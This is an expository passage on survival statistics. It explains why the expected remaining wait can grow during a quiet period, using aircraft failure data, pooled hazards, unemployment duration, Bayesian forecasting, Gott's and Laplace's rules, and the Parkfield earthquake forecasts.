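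Lindqvist's *Lecture Week 10 Supplement* (2005) gives part of the data and explains why 13 planes made 17 systems. Some units had a major overhaul, and the analysis counts each of these as two systems, one before the overhaul and one after. The next table gives the means for the planes in those notes, for Plane 7912, and for Plane 7916. The six intervals for Plane 7916 appear in *Improved estimation of positive powers of scale parameters of exponential distributions* (2026).

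| System | Number of intervals | Mean interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plane 7907 | 6 | 82 hours |
| Plane 7908, before overhaul | 13 | 142 hours |
| Plane 7908, after overhaul | 10 | 35 hours |
| Plane 7909, before overhaul | 24 | 71 hours |
| Plane 7909, after overhaul | 5 | 143 hours |
| Plane 7912 | 30 | 60 hours |
| Plane 7916 | 6 | 107 hours |

The means vary by a factor of four, and they differ within single planes as well as between planes. After its overhaul, the unit on Plane 7908 failed four times as often as before. The one on Plane 7909 failed half as often, but that figure depends on only five intervals, whose mean could easily be off by 45% by chance. The 94 intervals together have a mean of 80 hours. The mean remaining wait rises to 91 hours after 50 hours of running and to 110 hours after 100.

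The tests of whether each plane's own hazard was constant are weak. *Improved estimation* fits exponential distributions (with a minimum interval added) to Planes 7907 and 7916 and can't reject them, but six intervals per plane are too few to make rejection likely even if the distributions were wrong. For Plane 7912, *On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020) compares the thirty intervals with a fitted exponential curve and reports a p-value of 0.56, so the curve is an acceptable fit.

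The intervals in Plane 7912's record, which gave the growing remaining wait calculated earlier, had a coefficient of variation of about 1.2. Thirty intervals from an exponential distribution typically give a value within about 0.2 of 1, so chance alone could have produced most of the growth.

Lindqvist's own reanalysis is more informative because it uses all 17 systems at once. He fitted a model in which the hazard within an interval could rise or fall, the rate could drift as the system aged, and the systems could differ from one another. Letting the hazard vary within an interval turned out to be unnecessary, so exponential intervals were adequate. Letting the systems differ was clearly necessary. With the average rate set to 1, the variance of the rates was about 0.11, a standard deviation of about a third. These results agree with Proschan's, but Lindqvist also found a slight drift with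 age (p = 0.022), where Proschan had found none. By his estimate, doubling a system's operating age raised its failure rate by about 12%.

Putting 0.11 into the formula for gamma-distributed rates shows that, for a system picked at random from the fleet, the expected remaining wait grows by about one hour for every eight hours it runs without failing. This sorting effect is much weaker than in the pump example, where the two rates differed tenfold.

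There is one more complication. *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models* (2026) plots the failures of each plane in order and finds that they bunch together over time on Plane 7912 and spread out on Plane 7913. If a plane's rate drifts like this, its record mixes intervals from fast and slow periods, so even one plane can show a falling hazard without any change inside an interval. (Regional earthquake records, where the rate switches between busy and quiet spells, raise the same problem.)

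### Pooling can reverse a rising hazard

The mixture theorem covers units whose hazards are constant or falling. Most machines wear out, so their hazards rise. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, show that the hazard of a pooled population can fall even when the hazard of every machine in it rises. Their condition for two types amounts to the formula for h′(t) given above. The pooled hazard falls whenever the variance of the hazards among the survivors exceeds the average slope of those hazards.

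In one of their examples, 70% of the units wear out and 30% fail at a low constant rate. The lifetimes of the units that wear out follow a Weibull distribution with exponent 1.5, so their hazard rises with the square root of the running time. The time unit is arbitrary, but if it is 1,000 hours, these units last 117 hours on average, while the others last an average of 10,000 hours.

| Running time | Hazard of units that wear out, per 100 hours | Their share of the survivors | Pooled hazard, per 100 hours |
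|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0 | 70% | 0.003 |
| 50 hours | 0.72 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 100 hours | 1.02 | 54% | 0.56 |
| 200 hours | 1.44 | 26% | 0.38 |
| 300 hours | 1.77 | 7% | 0.13 |
| 500 hours | 2.28 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

The pooled hazard peaks at about 100 hours, when half of the units that wear out are still running, and then falls sharply. The expected remaining wait rises from about 3,100 hours at the start to 4,600 after 100 hours and 7,400 after 200. An engineer with only the pooled record would conclude that equipment that survives its first hundred hours gets steadily more reliable, when most of the units bought actually get less reliable with age.

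A small share of slow-failing units can be enough to make the pooled hazard fall. In another of their examples, 95% of the units have a hazard that grows exponentially, which is about as severe as wear gets in standard models. The other 5% have a constant hazard, one-twentieth of the first group's initial hazard. The pooled hazard begins to fall when only a tenth of the first group has failed. The average slope of the hazards (19, in their units) is at first slightly above their variance (17), but the variance overtakes it as the units that wear out fail.

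Gurland and Sethuraman compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Their practical worry was that engineers often pool data from different sources to get a larger sample and usually can't separate the sources afterward.

Mixing doesn't always cause a reversal. They could reverse every rising hazard they tried from the standard textbooks, at least at long running times, by mixing in some exponential distribution, but they also built an artificial one that could not be reversed this way. The groups also have to differ enough for the variance in their hazards to outweigh the average rise. In human mortality, which Finkelstein and Esaulova discuss, it apparently doesn't. The death rate rises roughly exponentially through adult life but levels off among the very old. A model reproduces this by assuming that each person's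 hazard keeps rising exponentially and that some people are frailer than others throughout. The frail die first, so the death rate of the survivors rises more slowly but doesn't fall. By contrast, in a mixed batch of miniature light bulbs that Finkelstein tested, the pooled hazard rose and then fell.

### Real change or sorting

A falling hazard in pooled data therefore has two possible explanations. Each unit may become less likely to fail the longer it goes without failing, or each unit's hazard may stay the same (or even rise) while the survivors increasingly consist of units that were less likely to fail from the start.

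A record with only one interval per unit can't distinguish a mix of fast and slow units from identical units that improve with use. Suppose a second city has 2,000 identical pumps that become less likely to fail as they are used. Each starts with a hazard of 5.5% a year, which falls to 2.3% by year 20 and 1.1% by year 50, matching the hazard column for the first city. The hazard determines the survival function, so first failures in the two cities follow the same distribution, and even two million of them from each city wouldn't help a statistician tell the cities apart.

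Second failures would easily distinguish the two cities. Suppose that a repair in the first city leaves a fast pump fast and a slow pump slow, while a repair in the second city restarts the bedding-in. In the first city, pumps that failed within 5 years will run for another 20 years on average after the repair, because most of them are fast, and pumps that lasted more than 50 years will average another 99 years. In the second city, both groups will average another 55 years. A correlation between the lengths of a unit's successive intervals therefore indicates sorting.

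Lindqvist makes the same point for reliability data, where differences between units become identifiable when several units share the same hidden factor or when each unit has several events. He adds that a single unit's record, however long, is not enough to tell whether the unit has always been slow or its past events have changed its rate.

Using repeated intervals also assumes that the unit's type stays the same after each event. Plane 7908 shows how this assumption can fail. Anyone who used its 13 intervals before the overhaul to predict the 10 after it would have expected a failure every 142 hours, but failures came every 35 hours.

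In both cities, a pump that has run for 20 years has an expected remaining wait of 87 years, so a forecaster can predict the current interval without knowing why. The explanation matters for predicting the next interval and for deciding whether shortening or lengthening the quiet period would help. Economists studying people looking for work have argued over both questions for decades.

### Why the long-term unemployed find work more slowly

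In the United States, the longer people have been out of work, the longer they can expect to keep waiting for a job. Among household heads in the main official survey from 2012 to 2019, the monthly chance of finding a job was 29% in the first six months of unemployment and 13.5% after that. If those chances stayed the same, someone newly out of work could expect to wait a little over three months, and someone past the six-month mark more than seven.

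The sorting explanation is that people with good prospects leave unemployment early. The alternative is that unemployment itself damages a person's chances, because skills fade, people lose heart or employers become wary. If so, getting people back to work sooner protects their later prospects. But if sorting is the cause, the people who will struggle already had poor prospects on their first day of unemployment, and help would be most useful then.

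Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, removed the sorting by using fictitious applicants. Between August 2011 and July 2012, they sent 12,054 résumés to 3,040 job openings in sales, customer service and office administration in the 100 largest metropolitan areas of the United States. About a quarter of the résumés showed a current job. The researchers randomly assigned the rest a current employment gap of 1 to 36 months, so résumés with long gaps were otherwise no worse on average than those with short ones. They then counted how many résumés received an interview request.

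The callback rate fell from about 7% after one month of unemployment to about 4% after eight, a drop of around 45%, and then stayed flat. For comparison, the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which résumés with typically black names received about 33% fewer callbacks than those with typically white names. They were surprised to find that applicants who had a job got fewer callbacks than applicants who had just lost one.

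This is good evidence of a real effect, at least on callbacks. The drop was steeper in cities where jobs were plentiful. Kroft and colleagues argue that this fits employers who use the gap as a clue to qualities they can't see on paper. A long gap suggests that other employers have met the applicant and said no, but it is a weaker clue where jobs are scarce, because good workers there have long gaps too. If skills faded at the same pace everywhere, the drop should not depend on the local job market.

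On this reading, employers reason about applicants as the city might reason about its pumps, but they also change an applicant's chances when they act on the inference. Sorting among workers then causes a real decline in the chances of each worker who stays unemployed. Kroft and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to try to divide the decline neatly into sorting and real change, because each contributes to the other.

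The researchers acknowledge limits to their experiment. It measured callbacks, not hires, and its invented applicants couldn't get discouraged or search less. They were also young, with an average age of 27, and applied for a narrow range of jobs.

Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2021), in *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, came at the problem from the other side and reached a different emphasis: sorting explains most of the decline. They begin by splitting the fall in the average chance of finding work from one period to the next into two parts. With Tᵈ for a person's chance in period d of unemployment, and averages and covariances taken over everyone still unemployed at the start of that period, it is

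average of (Tᵈ − Tᵈ⁺¹) + Cov(Tᵈ, Tᵈ⁺¹) / (1 − average of Tᵈ).

The first part is real change and the second is sorting. If each person's chance stays the same, the covariance is the variance of the chances across people, so this is the formula for h′(t) again, in discrete steps and with the sign reversed.

Nobody can observe a person's chance of finding work, only whether they find it, so Mueller and colleagues used job seekers' own expectations. Their main source was a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which 948 unemployed people between 2012 and 2019 estimated the probability that they would have a job within three months. If these answers predict who finds work, people's chances must differ, and the strength of the prediction gives a lower bound on how much.

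In their draft of July 2020, Mueller and colleagues report that a person who gave a probability 10 percentage points higher was about 6 points more likely to find a job in that time. Answers from three months earlier predicted job finding almost equally well, so the differences between people were lasting. Sorting requires this, because people who are slow to find work one month and fast the next don't build up among the long-term unemployed. From these correlations alone, Mueller and colleagues calculate that sorting can account for at least half of the observed decline.

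A fuller statistical model attributed 84.7% of the decline to sorting. The standard error is 36.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to well over 100%. The estimate favours sorting but would not by itself rule out a large real effect. The lower bound of one-half requires fewer assumptions and is probably the better argument.

A 45% drop in callbacks is hard to reconcile with a small role for real change unless few of the lost callbacks would have led to jobs. That may be the case, because an employer who skips an applicant over a long gap may be skipping someone the interview would have ruled out anyway. Mueller and colleagues cite Jarosch and Pilossoph (2018), who show that callbacks can fall without job-finding falling, and note that other résumé experiments have had mixed results.

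Repeated intervals, which would easily distinguish the two cities' pumps, have also been informative about unemployment. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alvarez and others that followed the same workers through more than one spell of unemployment. It found that an individual's chance of getting a job, if anything, rises as the spell goes on. If so, unemployment would resemble Gurland and Sethuraman's machines, with a hazard that falls for the pool but rises for each individual. But Kroft and colleagues caution that such studies need strong assumptions about how a worker's prospects in one spell relate to those in the next. A person who has lost a second job is some years older and perhaps in a different trade, so their prospects may have changed.

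Forecasts by people who had just lost their jobs were about right on average, but those by the long-term unemployed were far too optimistic. Mueller and colleagues followed individuals over time and found that they did not lower their estimates as the months went by. If sorting explains most of the decline, few of these people's prospects had worsened. Their prospects had probably been poor from the start without their knowing it, and they had not treated the months without work as evidence of that.

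## How a long silence changes the estimate of the rate

The long-term unemployed in that survey acted as if they already knew their chance of finding work. A forecaster who knows the rate λ of a Poisson process can ignore how long it has been since the last event, but Sornette and Knopoff point out that the process is memoryless only when the rate is known. Someone who has to estimate the rate from a short record must include the current silence in that record, and a long silence lowers the estimate.

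### Counting the unfinished interval

Sornette and Knopoff take n intervals, of which n − 1 are complete and the last is the open interval t. Their equation 11 estimates the mean interval as

(total of the completed intervals + t) / n.

Suppose a fault's earthquakes have been separated by five intervals totalling 100 years, and 20 years have passed since the last earthquake. The formula gives an estimate of 120/6 = 20 years, which grows by a sixth of a year with each further year without an earthquake.

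The divisor is wrong, however. The estimate is supposed to be the value that makes the record most probable. A completed interval of length x contributes a factor of λe^(−λx) to that probability, because the quiet lasted for x and then an earthquake came. The open interval contributes only e^(−λt), because no earthquake has ended it. If n now stands for the completed intervals alone, and T for the total time including the open interval, the likelihood of the record is

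L(λ) = λⁿe^(−λT).

The likelihood is largest when λ = n/T, so the estimated mean interval is T/n. Equation 11 includes one λ too many, which treats the current silence as if it had just ended in an earthquake. The correct estimate for the fault is 120/5 = 24 years.

The error is easiest to see on the day after an earthquake, when the open interval is almost zero. The five completed intervals average 20 years, but equation 11 gives 16.7 because it divides their total by six, counting the open interval as a sixth. Dividing by five, the correct divisor, gives an estimate of 20 years at first, 24 after 20 quiet years, and 28 after 40. Sornette and Knopoff were therefore right that the estimate grows, but their formula slightly understates how fast.

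Engineers meet the same problem when they stop a test while some components are still running. ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential MLE Solution with Right Censored Data* gives the textbook solution, which is to divide the total test time by the number of failures. The standard error is this estimate divided by the square root of the number of failures. For the fault, that is 24/√5, or about 11 years, which is much larger than the 4 years that the quiet has added to the estimate.

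### From an estimate to a forecast

Twenty-four years is the best single estimate of the mean interval. It isn't the expected remaining wait, because the true rate could be well above or below one earthquake every 24 years, and a forecast has to allow for both.

A Bayesian forecaster does this by starting with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before they look at the record. The most convenient choice is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ). Multiplying it by the likelihood gives

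λ^(a+n−1)e^(−(b+T)λ),

which is another gamma distribution, with shape a + n and rate b + T. The prior therefore works much like an earlier record of a events in b years.

For any particular rate, the expected remaining wait is 1/λ, and the probability of no event for a further time w is e^(−λw). Averaging each of these over the updated distribution gives

m = (b + T)/(a + n − 1)

and

P(no event for a further time w) = ((b + T)/(b + T + w))^(a+n).

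The first formula holds only if a + n is greater than 1. During a quiet period, only T increases, so each quiet year adds 1/(a + n − 1) years to the expected remaining wait.

With a = b = 0, the prior is proportional to 1/λ. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, favour this prior because it gives the same answer whether the forecaster measures time in days or in years. The area under it is infinite, so it isn't a proper probability distribution, but the updated distribution is proper once the record contains one completed interval. The table applies this prior to the fault with five completed intervals and to another with fifty, averaging 20 years in both records.

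| Quiet years so far | Five intervals: remaining wait | Five intervals: chance of an event within 10 years | Fifty intervals: remaining wait | Fifty intervals: chance of an event within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 years | 38% | 20.4 years | 39% |
| 20 | 30 years | 33% | 20.8 years | 39% |
| 40 | 35 years | 29% | 21.2 years | 38% |
| 100 | 50 years | 22% | 22.4 years | 36% |

When a forecaster has only five past intervals between events, as forecasters did for earthquakes at Parkfield, California, in the 1980s, each quiet year adds three months to the expected wait. A forecaster with fifty intervals can practically ignore the silence.

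After 20 quiet years, the expected wait is 30 years, not 24, because the possible slow rates raise the average wait, as the slow pumps did. They have less effect on the median, which is about 18 years.

The choice of prior also matters when data are few. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible (a = 1, b = 0), gives an expected wait of 120/5 = 24 years for the same record. Many people would call either prior uninformative, but switching between them changes the expected wait by 6 years, more than the 5-year change from the 20 quiet years. For the fault with fifty intervals, the switch changes it by about five months.

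Suppose the forecaster also has ten intervals totalling 200 years from similar faults and treats them as if they came from this one. Then a = 10 and b = 200. After 20 quiet years the expected wait is 320/14, or 22.9 years, and after 40 it is 24.3 years. Each quiet year now adds less than a month. These figures depend on the assumption that the faults share a rate.

Sevilla and Erdil use the example of Chile, where earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more struck in February 2010, April 2014 and September 2015. Writing in 2022, they rounded this to completed intervals of four years and one year, followed by seven quiet years. With n = 2 intervals and T = 12 years, the probability of no such earthquake in the next 7.5 years was (12/19.5)², or 38%. Treating the best estimate of one every six years as certain would have given 29%.

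They also tried a record going back to 1906, with 13 completed intervals in 116.5 years, and got 44%. By the formula for m, the expected remaining wait is 12 years with the short record and 9.7 with the long one. The short record gives both a higher chance of an earthquake within 7.5 years and a longer expected wait because it leaves more room for very fast rates, which make an early earthquake likely, and for very slow ones, which raise the mean. A quiet year adds one year to the expected wait with the short record and one month with the long one.

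### The fault stays the same

The algebra is the same as for the mixed pumps. The formula for m is the straight line found earlier for a population with gamma-distributed rates, with the variance of the rates divided by the square of their mean equal to 1/(a + n). With a = 0 and five completed intervals, this ratio is 0.2. It was about 0.11 for the air conditioners in the jet fleet, so a forecaster with nine completed intervals is about as unsure of one unit's rate as someone who draws a unit at random from that fleet and knows only how the rates vary.

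The fleet contained both fast and slow units, and the fast ones dropped out first. Here there is one fault with one rate, and the other rates are possibilities the forecaster can't yet exclude. The longer the quiet lasts, the less plausible the fast rates become. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives the example of a radioactive material whose half-life the observer doesn't know. The longer a particle goes without decaying, the longer the observer should expect it to last, because the observer's estimate of the half-life rises even though the particle's physical properties stay the same.

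Two forecasters, one with five recorded intervals and the other with fifty, can therefore give different expected waits for the same fault on the same day without either having made a mistake. Collecting more intervals would make the growth in the first forecaster's expected wait disappear, because the intervals would turn out to be exponential with a single rate. For a fleet of unlike machines, more intervals might instead confirm the growth.

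A long silence also affects the forecast after the next earthquake. In a renewal process with a known distribution, each event returns the expected wait to its starting value. Here, the expected wait was 25 years just after the last earthquake and 35 after 40 quiet years. If the fault then breaks, the record holds six intervals in 140 years, and the expected wait drops to 140/5 = 28 years instead of 25, because the long quiet is still evidence that the fault is slow.

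The expected wait rises with every year that passes without an earthquake, but the forecaster can't expect it to rise on average, because an earthquake would lower it by much more. After 20 quiet years, the expected wait is 30 years and the chance of an earthquake in the next year is about 4%. An earthquake would cut the expected wait by about 6 years, to 24, while another quiet year would add a quarter of a year. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel.

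### When nothing has happened yet

The formulas can also deal with an event that has not happened at all during the period of observation, so that n = 0. With the 1/λ prior they break down, because nearly all the weight goes to rates close to zero and the forecast is that the event will never happen. With the uniform prior, they give

P(no event for a further time w) = T/(T + w).

After 50 years without the event, there is an even chance of waiting at least 50 more years and a one-in-ten chance of waiting at least 450 more. The median further wait always equals the time already passed. The mean further wait is infinite (a + n − 1 is zero) because the uniform prior leaves considerable weight on extremely slow rates.

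This is the continuous version of a much older result. Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown fraction p of white balls, and returning each ball after the draw. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the chance of n white balls in a row is the average of pⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). After n white balls, the chance that the next k are also white is therefore

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

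With k = 1 this becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The chance that the run continues for at least another n + 1 draws is exactly one half, so the run has about an even chance of doubling, although the chance of drawing a white ball is the same on every draw.

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, recounts how John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and others ridiculed the rule. Laplace had made it easier to ridicule by using it to calculate, from 5,000 years of daily sunrises, odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* traces the weakness to the assumption that all frequencies are equally plausible beforehand. Anyone who knows why the sun rises has strong reasons to reject most of them. Even in Laplace's time, "always" and "never" deserved more weight than a frequency of, say, 37%.

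The rule has another defect for events in continuous time, because someone has to decide what counts as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have recorded no earthquake in ten years and want the probability of another quiet decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Their answers differ because their priors gave a quiet decade different probabilities, 1/2 for the first seismologist and 1/11 for the second. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2, which agrees with T/(T + w).

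Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend T/(T + w) when there are no events on record. They describe it as the 1/λ prior with one "virtual" event added to the count. They warn that the virtual event makes very low rates implausible, so the formula gives poor guidance when the observation period has been short and there is good reason to think the event takes a long time to happen. For example, the formula gives a dam that has stood for one year a 50% chance of failing by the end of its second, which is too high.

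### Gott's argument from present age

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula without mentioning a rate. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw nothing special in the timing of his visit, so he reasoned that it had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If his visit came at the start of that middle half, the Wall would last another three times its present age, and if it came at the end, another third of its present age. As Gott later recalled, he told a friend that there was a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

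Gott (1993) published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, with a 95% range for the remaining lifetime from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. The general rule is that something of age T has probability 1/(1 + Y) of lasting at least Y times its age again. If w is the further time YT, this probability is T/(T + w).

Outcomes have usually fallen within the range the rule predicts. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports a test on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his paper appeared. Their remaining time in office fell within the range in 295 cases and outside it in 17, with one still undecided. He also listed the 44 plays and musicals then running in New York. Ord notes that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the range.

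The physicist Carlton Caves thought these successes meant very little. In any group chosen without regard to age, about half of the members are in the first half of their lives, and about 95% are in the middle 95%. This is true however their lifetimes vary, so a forecaster learns nothing from it about a member whose age is known. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he gives the example of a woman on her 50th birthday. By Gott's rule, she has a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

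In December 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, six of them over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each of the six had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six had died and that he would have won every bet. Gott answered that his formula applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. This restriction protects the rule but removes most of its usefulness, since a forecaster nearly always knows whether something is old or young for its kind.

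Caves argues that learning the age of something should rule out all shorter durations and leave the relative probabilities of the longer ones unchanged. The probability that something of age t lasts at least another u is then S(t + u)/S(t), where S is the survival function, and it doesn't depend on the visit being random. Gott's rule follows only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, a power law with exponent 1.

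Gott defends the rule with a Bayesian derivation. He starts from a prior on the total duration D that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, so its density is proportional to 1/D. He multiplies this by another 1/D, because a visitor to something long-lived is less likely to find it at exactly the observed age. The result, 1/D², gives his rule. Caves objects that this leaves out a factor of D, which cancels the second 1/D. Something long-lived is more likely to be in progress when a visitor arrives, just as a passenger is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses.

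The dispute is about what the prior describes. Caves is right if it describes the durations of all such things. If it describes only those in progress when someone looks, it already includes the factor of D and Gott's rule follows, as Caves points out. He accepts the rule as the best choice when a forecaster can't identify any timescale for the phenomenon. Gott says he uses the prior because he doesn't know the scale, not because he thinks there is none, and he agrees that data on past cases may give a more accurate forecast.

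So they mostly differ on how often a forecaster knows that little, and Caves seems to have the stronger case. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for 100 years. Gott's rule gave them about a 50% chance of going another 99 years without a title. If each of the 30 clubs had an equal chance every year, the probability would have been 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016. Their years without a title were much less informative than the fact that 30 clubs compete for one title a year, which is the kind of information the gamma prior can include.

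Gott's assumption about the random visit also explains the virtual event. In a Poisson process, the time from a random moment back to the last event has the same exponential distribution as a complete interval, so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood instead of e^(−λt). This has the same effect as one extra event. The same argument could justify the divisor in Sornette and Knopoff's equation 11 for someone who picks a date at random and counts back a fixed number of earthquakes. But they don't make that argument, and it doesn't apply to a forecaster who began the record at a particular earthquake and has watched ever since.

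### The Lindy effect and why it fails for human ages

The idea that things that have lasted a long time can be expected to last a long time more is also called the Lindy effect, after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long careers would last. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot stated it in 1982, and the essayist Nassim Taleb popularized it in 2012 with the example of a book that has been in print for 40 years and can be expected to stay in print for 40 more. Ord points out that people use the name for several claims. Some use it to say that the mean remaining life equals the present age (the power law with exponent 2), and others that the median does (exponent 1), but these can't both be true of the same thing.

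Taleb suggests that such things grow more robust as they age. Ord shows that nothing of the kind is necessary. He assumes a constant hazard that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum K. Averaging the exponential survival functions over that range gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

Once t is long compared with 1/K, the survival function is very nearly 1/(Kt), and the median remaining life equals the age. Expected remaining life can grow with age even if the thing is wearing out. If the hazard rises in proportion to age but its scale is just as uncertain, the long-run survival function falls as 1/t². The mean remaining life then equals the age, although every hazard the forecaster considers is rising.

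The expected remaining wait grows without limit only if the forecaster regards rates arbitrarily close to zero as possible. If they are certain that the rate is above some minimum, the expected remaining wait levels off during a long silence, as it did for the pumps.

The test for the effect in *some misunderstanding of life expectancy with some good news* (2021) is stricter than necessary. It divides the average total lifetime of everything that survives past age K by K, and checks whether the ratio stays above 1 as K becomes very large. If the ratio falls to 1, the paper concludes that life expectancy decreases with age. That doesn't follow, because for the Weibull distribution with exponent 1/2, the ratio falls to 1 even though the expected remaining wait grows forever, only more slowly than in proportion to age.

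Human ages break the rule because the death rate rises exponentially with age. Richmond and Roehner (2015), in *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law*, find that above the age of 35 the death rate doubles about every ten years, and that this continues past 100. Ord shows that when the hazard rises exponentially, uncertainty about its scale can't produce a Lindy effect in the long run. A forecaster who knew the ten-year doubling time but not the overall level of human mortality would find that expected remaining life levelled off at about 14 years.

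The other reason is that death rates are already well known. Life tables summarise the deaths of millions of people, so one more person's survival to 90 hardly changes an actuary's estimate of the death rate at 91.

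## The 1989 forecasts for California faults and how they fared

Geophysicists trying to forecast the next earthquake at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas Fault in central California, had only five intervals to work from. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, at intervals of about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. The mean was 21.9 years, so by the mid-1980s the next one seemed likely soon. In 1985, two researchers put the chance of an earthquake before 1993 at 95%. In 1989, Davis, Jackson and Kagan put the chance for the next five years at about one in three, and expected it to fall with each year that passed without one.

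### The 1985 forecast and the earthquake it left out

Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, regarded the Parkfield shocks as characteristic earthquakes, meaning repeats of one event that break the same stretch of fault in the same way. Their best evidence came from the two most recent shocks, in 1934 and 1966. Each followed a magnitude 5.1 foreshock by 17 minutes, and both started at the same place and spread in the same direction. Records of the 1922 earthquake from distant seismographs matched too. The evidence for the older shocks was weaker, and no seismograms showed where those of 1881 and 1901 had started.

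In their mechanical model of the timing, plate motion loads the fault at a steady 2.8 centimetres a year, each earthquake releases about 60 centimetres of slip, and the fault breaks when the stress reaches a fixed limit. That gives an earthquake roughly every 21 years. A disturbance can set one off early, but none can come late, because the fault can't hold more stress than the limit. If the model is right, the answer to the 1989 question is a firm no.

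The 1934 earthquake didn't fit, because it came about a decade too soon. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a magnitude 5.0 shock 55 hours earlier had triggered it. They also pointed out that the 1966 earthquake came 44 years after the one in 1922, which is twice the mean interval, as if the fault had returned to its schedule. So they left 1934 out of the calculation but kept its place in the sequence, making 1857 number 1, 1922 number 4 and 1966 number 6. The line that best fits the other five dates is

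date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number.

All five earthquakes lie within about a year and a half of the line. For the seventh earthquake, the line gives the beginning of 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.2 years, so the forecast was for an earthquake before 1993.

Most of the forecast's precision came from leaving out the 1934 earthquake, the one date that showed how irregular the intervals could be. The same regression on all six dates puts the seventh earthquake in 1983, with a 95% interval of nearly 17 years either way, from 1967 to 2000.

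In an endnote, Bakun and Lindh call the significance of their 95% interval "extremely limited", because it rests on so few points and the errors don't look Gaussian. In the same note, they give a 67% chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993 from a different analysis, and 31% for a Poisson process with the same mean interval. But the US Geological Survey (USGS), where both men worked, publicly announced a probability of "over 90 percent" for 1985 to 1993.

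### Savage's objections

Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, called the explanation of the 1934 earthquake ad hoc. He wrote that a less contrived forecast would have put the probability of an earthquake from 1985 to 1993 at about 60%, plus or minus 20 percentage points. Given that none had occurred by 1990, the probability for the last three of those years would have been about 30%, plus or minus 15 points.

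Savage went further in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993). A 95% confidence interval normally leaves 2.5% for dates before it and 2.5% for dates after it. By 1985 the early dates had passed without an earthquake, so he put the whole 5% at the late end. That moves the deadline from January 1993 to October 1991, so the forecast had failed more than a year before its official end.

Savage also argued that even if an earthquake came soon, simpler theories would explain it better than the theory behind the forecast. He put the chance of an earthquake before 1993 at 60%, so one in that period would have favoured the 95% forecast over his by only 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. None came, which favoured his forecast by 40 to 5, or 8 to 1.

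Three weeks before the deadline, the Los Angeles Times' *Odds of Quake Put Too High, 3 Scientists Say* (1992) quoted other critics, researchers from Santa Cruz, who thought it a mistake to draw such a high probability from six earthquakes. The review *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994) later described the studies behind the 95% figure as apparently "over-simplified".

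### How Davis, Jackson and Kagan got 34%

Davis, Jackson and Kagan had estimated a much lower probability for Parkfield while the 1985 forecast was still running. In *The longer it has been since the last earthquake* (1989), they assumed lognormal intervals, as other forecasters had, but changed how the forecast used the record. Each change lowered the probability substantially.

They first estimated the spread of the intervals from each fault's own record instead of using a generic value from faults elsewhere. One generic value, from a 1987 compilation by Nishenko and Buland, was a coefficient of variation of 0.21. The five Parkfield intervals have an estimated median of 20.9 years and a spread σ of 0.35. For mid-1988, 22 years after the last earthquake, a lognormal distribution with that median gives a 72% chance of an earthquake within five years if the generic spread is used, and 47%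 if the local spread is used.

They also counted the open interval, which they called the "seismic drought", and allowed for the possibility that the estimates of the median and spread were wrong. Instead of choosing the best pair of values, they averaged over all of them, weighting each pair by its likelihood. If L is the likelihood of a pair given the completed intervals, and S is the survival function for that pair, the probability of an earthquake within a further time w is

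1 − (sum of L × S(t + w)) / (sum of L × S(t)),

where the sums run over all pairs. Multiplying L by S(t) brings in the open interval, so each further quiet year shifts the weight towards longer medians and larger spreads.

In the simplest version of this average, every value of the median's logarithm and every value of σ counts equally before the data come in. The average then has an exact formula based on Student's t distribution. For Parkfield, the averaged chance that an interval lasts beyond 22 years is 0.458, and beyond 27 years it is 0.302. The probability of an earthquake in the five years from mid-1988 is therefore 1 − 0.302/0.458, or 34%. This five-year probability peaks late in 1988 and then declines.

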